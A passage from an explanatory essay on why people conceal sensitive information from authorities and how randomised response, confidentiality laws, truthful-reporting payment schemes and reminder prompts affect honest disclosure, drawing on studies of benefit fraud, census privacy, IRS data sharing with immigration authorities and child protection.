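Van der Heijden and colleagues tested the method in 1995 on people in three Dutch cities whom the authorities had already caught committing benefit fraud. The interviewers, who didn't know about the fraud, asked them whether they had ever failed to declare part of their income. The respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out about the fraud.

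| Method | People asked | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing answers into a computer | 47 | 19% |
| Direct question from an interviewer | 99 | 25% |
| Randomised response with dice | 96 | 43% |
| Randomised response with cards | 105 | 49% |

In the card version, the respondent drew one card from each of two stacks. Four-fifths of the left stack was red, compared with one-fifth of the right. People whose true answer was yes named the colour of the left card, and the others named the colour of the right card, so nobody had to say "yes".

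Randomised response nearly doubled the admissions, but about half of these people still denied something the authorities had already punished them for. Some may not have thought of what they did as failing to declare income. Fear seems to explain some of the other denials, because people still on unemployment benefit admitted less than people who had left the benefit system. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest that the method largely removes embarrassment but does less to reduce the fear of repercussions, which is the main reason Ruta stays quiet.

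The cards did better in a survey of the general population. Asked directly by interviewers, 16 percent of people said they had a personal loan of more than 1,000 guilders. Under the card method, 30 percent did. The share in the Dutch credit register was also 30 percent. But a loan is only mildly embarrassing, and nobody loses a benefit for having one.

Randomised response can also backfire. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments in which people worried that others would mistake an innocent answer for an admission. Some of the resulting estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and some were negative. This can happen if residents who are not in distress refuse to say yes when the coin tells them to. If only 20 percent of the city says yes, the formula gives a distress rate of minus 10 percent.

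An analyst can tell that a negative estimate is wrong, but nobody would notice if the same refusals lowered the estimate from 10 percent to 4. The problem disappeared when the experimenters presented the behaviour as desirable, and a small change to the method made it less severe. Naming a colour may also feel less like confessing than saying yes, and the Dutch respondents were less suspicious of the cards than of the dice.

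### Separating measurement from enforcement

An agency that needs exact records can't let people answer by coin toss. It can instead promise by law that officials will use the answers only for statistics. West Germany's 1983 census law also let municipalities use census forms to check and correct their registers of residents. The law forbade officials to use the answers against the person who gave them, but the German Federal Constitutional Court (1983) found this safeguard too weak and struck down the provision on correcting registers. Registration offices passed data on to other authorities, so citizens couldn't foresee who would use their answers.

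The judges argued that confidentiality protects the statistics as well as the citizen, because people who don't trust it may not answer truthfully. They allowed a compulsory census but required more safeguards. For example, officials had to delete names and addresses as soon as possible, and census takers could not work close to their own homes.

In the United States, federal law forbids the Census Bureau from giving identifiable answers to anyone, including other agencies and the police. Yet WHQR (2025) reports that 28 percent of people surveyed in 2018 were very or extremely concerned that the bureau would not keep their answers to the 2020 census confidential. OPB (2025) reports that about a quarter had the same level of concern that other agencies would get the answers or that someone would use them against the respondent, and that these worries were more common among people of colour.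 If people with these concerns stay out of the count, the data will have gaps where an agency most needs a reliable total.

The bureau must also stop outsiders from identifying people in its published tables. For some of the 2020 tables it used central differential privacy, in which the agency holds the true answers and adds random noise before publication. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned noise from all the bureau's statistics. The department now allows the bureau only to publish coarser figures or, as a last resort, to withhold them. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes a department spokesperson who said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical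 Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data or both.

The ban doesn't give immigration officers anybody's census form, and noise in published tables never protected people from the bureau itself. The ban may do more harm by removing numbers that could reveal when people are hiding elsewhere. By August 2026 the bureau had indefinitely delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey. *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) explains that health researchers at Georgetown University use that survey to estimate how many children lack insurance. Without the results, a state would find it harder to tell whether families no longer needed Medicaid or had become afraid to enrol.

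### When a government withdraws the promise

Immigrants who can't get a Social Security number can still file US tax returns with a special taxpayer number, and for years the government encouraged them to do so. According to the think tank Brookings, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that it had no authority to share their tax data with ICE. In April 2025 the IRS signed an agreement to share it.

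ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first, but the IRS accepted requests with any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code. A judge stopped the practice after the IRS had handed over 47,289 records. An appeals court upheld the ban in September 2026, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026).

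The reaction went well beyond the people whose records ICE received. María José Solís, who runs a bilingual tax firm in Maryland, said that more than 550 regular clients, about 15 percent of the total, had not come back by mid-April (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes*, 2026). Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026) reports that immigrants' filings also fell sharply at a nonprofit in New Bedford, Massachusetts.

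Neither case isolates the effect of the broken promise. ICE's arrests around Washington had risen nearly fivefold, some of Solís's clients had been deported or moved away, and new rules had cut many families' refunds. The Yale Budget Lab's estimate that the government will lose $147 billion to $479 billion in tax over ten years also includes the effects of lower migration and more deportations.

Unlike the assurance to Medicaid patients, tax confidentiality rested on a law that Congress had tightened after the Watergate scandal. The courts enforced that law, but only after the addresses had been shared. Tara Watson, an economist at Brookings, expects fewer immigrants to file tax returns for many years, even under a different administration.

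An agency can rely less on promises if it never holds the complete data. In the Dutch fraud study, the social security department knew who had committed fraud, the interview company had the addresses, and the researchers received the answers without addresses. No party had all three, although any two could have put them together by breaking the rules. Randomised response gives stronger protection, because a later government that seized every answer still couldn't find out how Ruta's coins had landed.

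### Paying for the truth

Economists have designed payments that reward honesty even when nobody can check the answer. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the payment depends on how well one person's answer predicts another's.

Suppose that if a resident is in distress, there is a 50 percent chance that a randomly chosen neighbour is too, and that otherwise the chance is 20 percent. The city turns Ruta's answer into a forecast q of 0.5 or 0.2 and pays her, in dollars,

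10 × (1 − (a − q)²)

where a is 1 if the neighbour reports distress and 0 if not. Her average payment would be:

| | Ruta reports distress | Ruta says she is fine |
|---|---|---|
| She is in distress and the neighbour is honest | $7.50 | $6.60 |
| She is fine and the neighbour is honest | $7.50 | $8.40 |
| The neighbour says "fine" whatever the truth | $7.50 | $9.60 |

If her neighbour is honest, Ruta earns most by being honest too. But when she is in distress, honesty earns her only 90 cents more than lying. If she would give up $1,000 to avoid a compulsory visit, the city would have to multiply all the payments by more than 1,100 to keep honesty the better choice for her, and it would then pay over $8,000 for an honest report of distress.

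The last row is even worse for the city. If everyone agrees to say "fine", everyone earns $9.60, more than anyone would earn by reporting honestly. Residents who fear the visit already want to tell that lie, and the scheme would also pay them to tell it.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It pays for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

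log(actual share giving it ÷ typical predicted share)

People tend to treat their own condition as evidence about everyone else's, so someone in distress expects distress to be more common than others think, and therefore expects an honest answer to score well. If 30 percent report distress and the typical prediction was 20 percent, reporting distress scores log(1.5), or 0.41, while reporting "fine" scores −0.13.

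This also fails once enough people hide their distress, because honest reporting is the best strategy only for someone who expects others to report honestly. If people typically still predict that 20 percent will admit distress but only 10 percent do, an honest report of distress scores −0.69 and "fine" scores 0.12.

The serum has had some success where honesty was safe. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed psychologists about questionable research practices. Those who were told that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity admitted to more of them. However, their answers were anonymous, so the small incentive didn't have to outweigh a large penalty.

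### Making the visit less frightening

Making the visit less unwelcome directly reduces the reason to lie. In the theory section's city, residents would understate their distress by up to two points to avoid a visit, so a cut-off of 5 missed a fifth of residents. If they disliked the visit half as much, they would understate by at most one point, and the city would miss only a tenth. Lowering the cut-off to 4 would have the same effect, but it would burden people who don't need a visit.

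If residents could refuse the visit, they would have little reason to hide their distress, although some who need help would turn it down. In the second year of compulsory visits, 200 of the 500 residents in distress admitted it, and staff helped 190. If making visits voluntary brought the number who admit it back to 400, at least 191 of them, or about 48 percent, would have to accept a visit for the city to help more people than it did that year.

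The closest trials of making honest reporting safer come from American child protection. In the early 2000s, Minnesota randomly assigned families reported for less serious concerns to either a standard investigation or a "family assessment", in which caseworkers offered help and did not rule on whether a parent was at fault. Assessed families later had somewhat fewer new reports than investigated families, but in a later Illinois trial they had more.

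Neither result shows whether parents became more honest. New reports could fall because children were safer or because less was discovered, and they could rise because parents who trusted a caseworker disclosed more. A better trial would compare what parents tell the agency with what similar parents say anonymously. The soldiers expressed more interest in care on an anonymous form, which suggests that some people want help and fear only having a record of asking for it.

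### Prompts to report honestly

A prompt changes what people read before they answer, without changing the rules or penalties. *Catch me if you can* (Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, 2025) tested prompts on 9,833 people claiming unemployment benefit in a US state. Claimants have to say each week whether they worked, and the agency reduces their benefit if they earned anything. Greene works for the consultancy Deloitte.

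The researchers randomly assigned claimants to a control group or to one of several pop-up messages, shown after a claimant reported no earnings. One message said that 98 or 99 out of 100 people in the claimant's county report accurately. Others warned of audits or penalties, or said that misreporting could affect other unemployed people. A machine-learning model gave each claimant a fraud-risk score from 1 to 100, but people received messages whatever their score.

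Over three weeks in 2016, the messages had no clear effect on average. About 4.4 percent of the control group's weekly claims reported work, and the messages raised this by half a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.145). The effect was concentrated among the claimants with the highest scores:

| Risk score | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of the scale | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| Highest fifth | 3.5% | 7.1% |
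| Highest tenth | 3.4% | 8.5% |

Messages about penalties, audits, other people's honesty and harm to others all had a reliable effect, but a plain reminder to report earnings did not. Because the messages were assigned at random, they very probably caused the rise in reporting. But the researchers had too few audits to check whether the extra reports were true, or how many people went on hiding their earnings. The agency also kept the details of the model secret so that people couldn't game it.

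Hauser and colleagues estimate that the messages led high-risk claimants to disclose about $23,000 in earnings over three weeks, which would come to $400,000 over a year. The annual figure assumes that people keep responding to a pop-up they see every week, and three weeks is too short to know whether they do.

A false flag does much less harm here than in Amsterdam or Sweden, since an honest claimant loses only a few seconds reading a message. But the same approach could make avoidance worse. A claimant who reads "we verify your earnings" learns that lying is risky, but if Ruta read that the city verified answers about distress, she might conclude that it was already watching her and stop answering the phone.

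### Is concealment justified?

Some people defend concealment as self-protection. If a visit can end in a hospital ward, Ruta may know better than the city whether it would help her, and lying may be her only way to refuse. Taxpayers who stopped filing after the IRS agreement could say events proved them right. Punishing concealment can also add to the harm, as Hauser and colleagues note, because a fine makes a poor claimant poorer and more likely to commit fraud again.

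On this view, widespread hiding also shows that something is wrong with the intervention. But successful hiding looks like good health, so it can serve as a warning only if someone measures it separately, for instance with an anonymous survey or randomised response. People can also hide from a good intervention if they have heard false rumours about it.

People who hold the opposing view point to those harmed by someone else's concealment. A parent who hides a child's injuries is deciding for someone who can't choose. A patient who hides suicidal thoughts may be too ill to judge what would help. In a benefit programme with a fixed number of places, a comfortable household that understates its possessions takes a place from a poorer one. Even Ruta's lie affects others, because it trains the model to classify people like her as fine, including those who would have welcomed a visit.

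These objections are stronger in some cases than in others. An adult who refuses help for herself has a claim to be left alone even if the help would work. A parent's wish for privacy counts for much less if a child is in danger, so for children a great deal depends on how the intervention affects them.

Research on foster care shows how hard it is to generalise about whether honest reporting helps children. Some investigators recommend removing a child more readily than others, and families get an investigator more or less by chance, so economists can compare similar children who had stricter and more lenient investigators. Joseph Doyle found in 2007 that Illinois children in borderline cases tended to do better if they stayed at home. In 2022 Max Gross and Jason Baron found that foster care in Michigan made children in borderline cases safer and improved their results at school. A mother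 who hid a borderline problem may therefore have protected her child in Illinois but harmed her child in Michigan.

Both studies cover only families whom an investigator had already met, and families who hide successfully may differ from them. To learn about people like Ruta, a city could make visits compulsory in some randomly chosen districts and voluntary in the rest, then compare all the residents, regardless of what they said on the phone. If the compulsory districts had more evictions and deaths, that would suggest people have good reason to hide. If they had fewer, hiding would be causing deaths and evictions, and the case for persuading or even compelling people to accept visits would be stronger. Deaths are the hardest outcome to misreport, but a small city would have too few to compare. Evictions are more common, and a court records them even if the tenant never opens her post.
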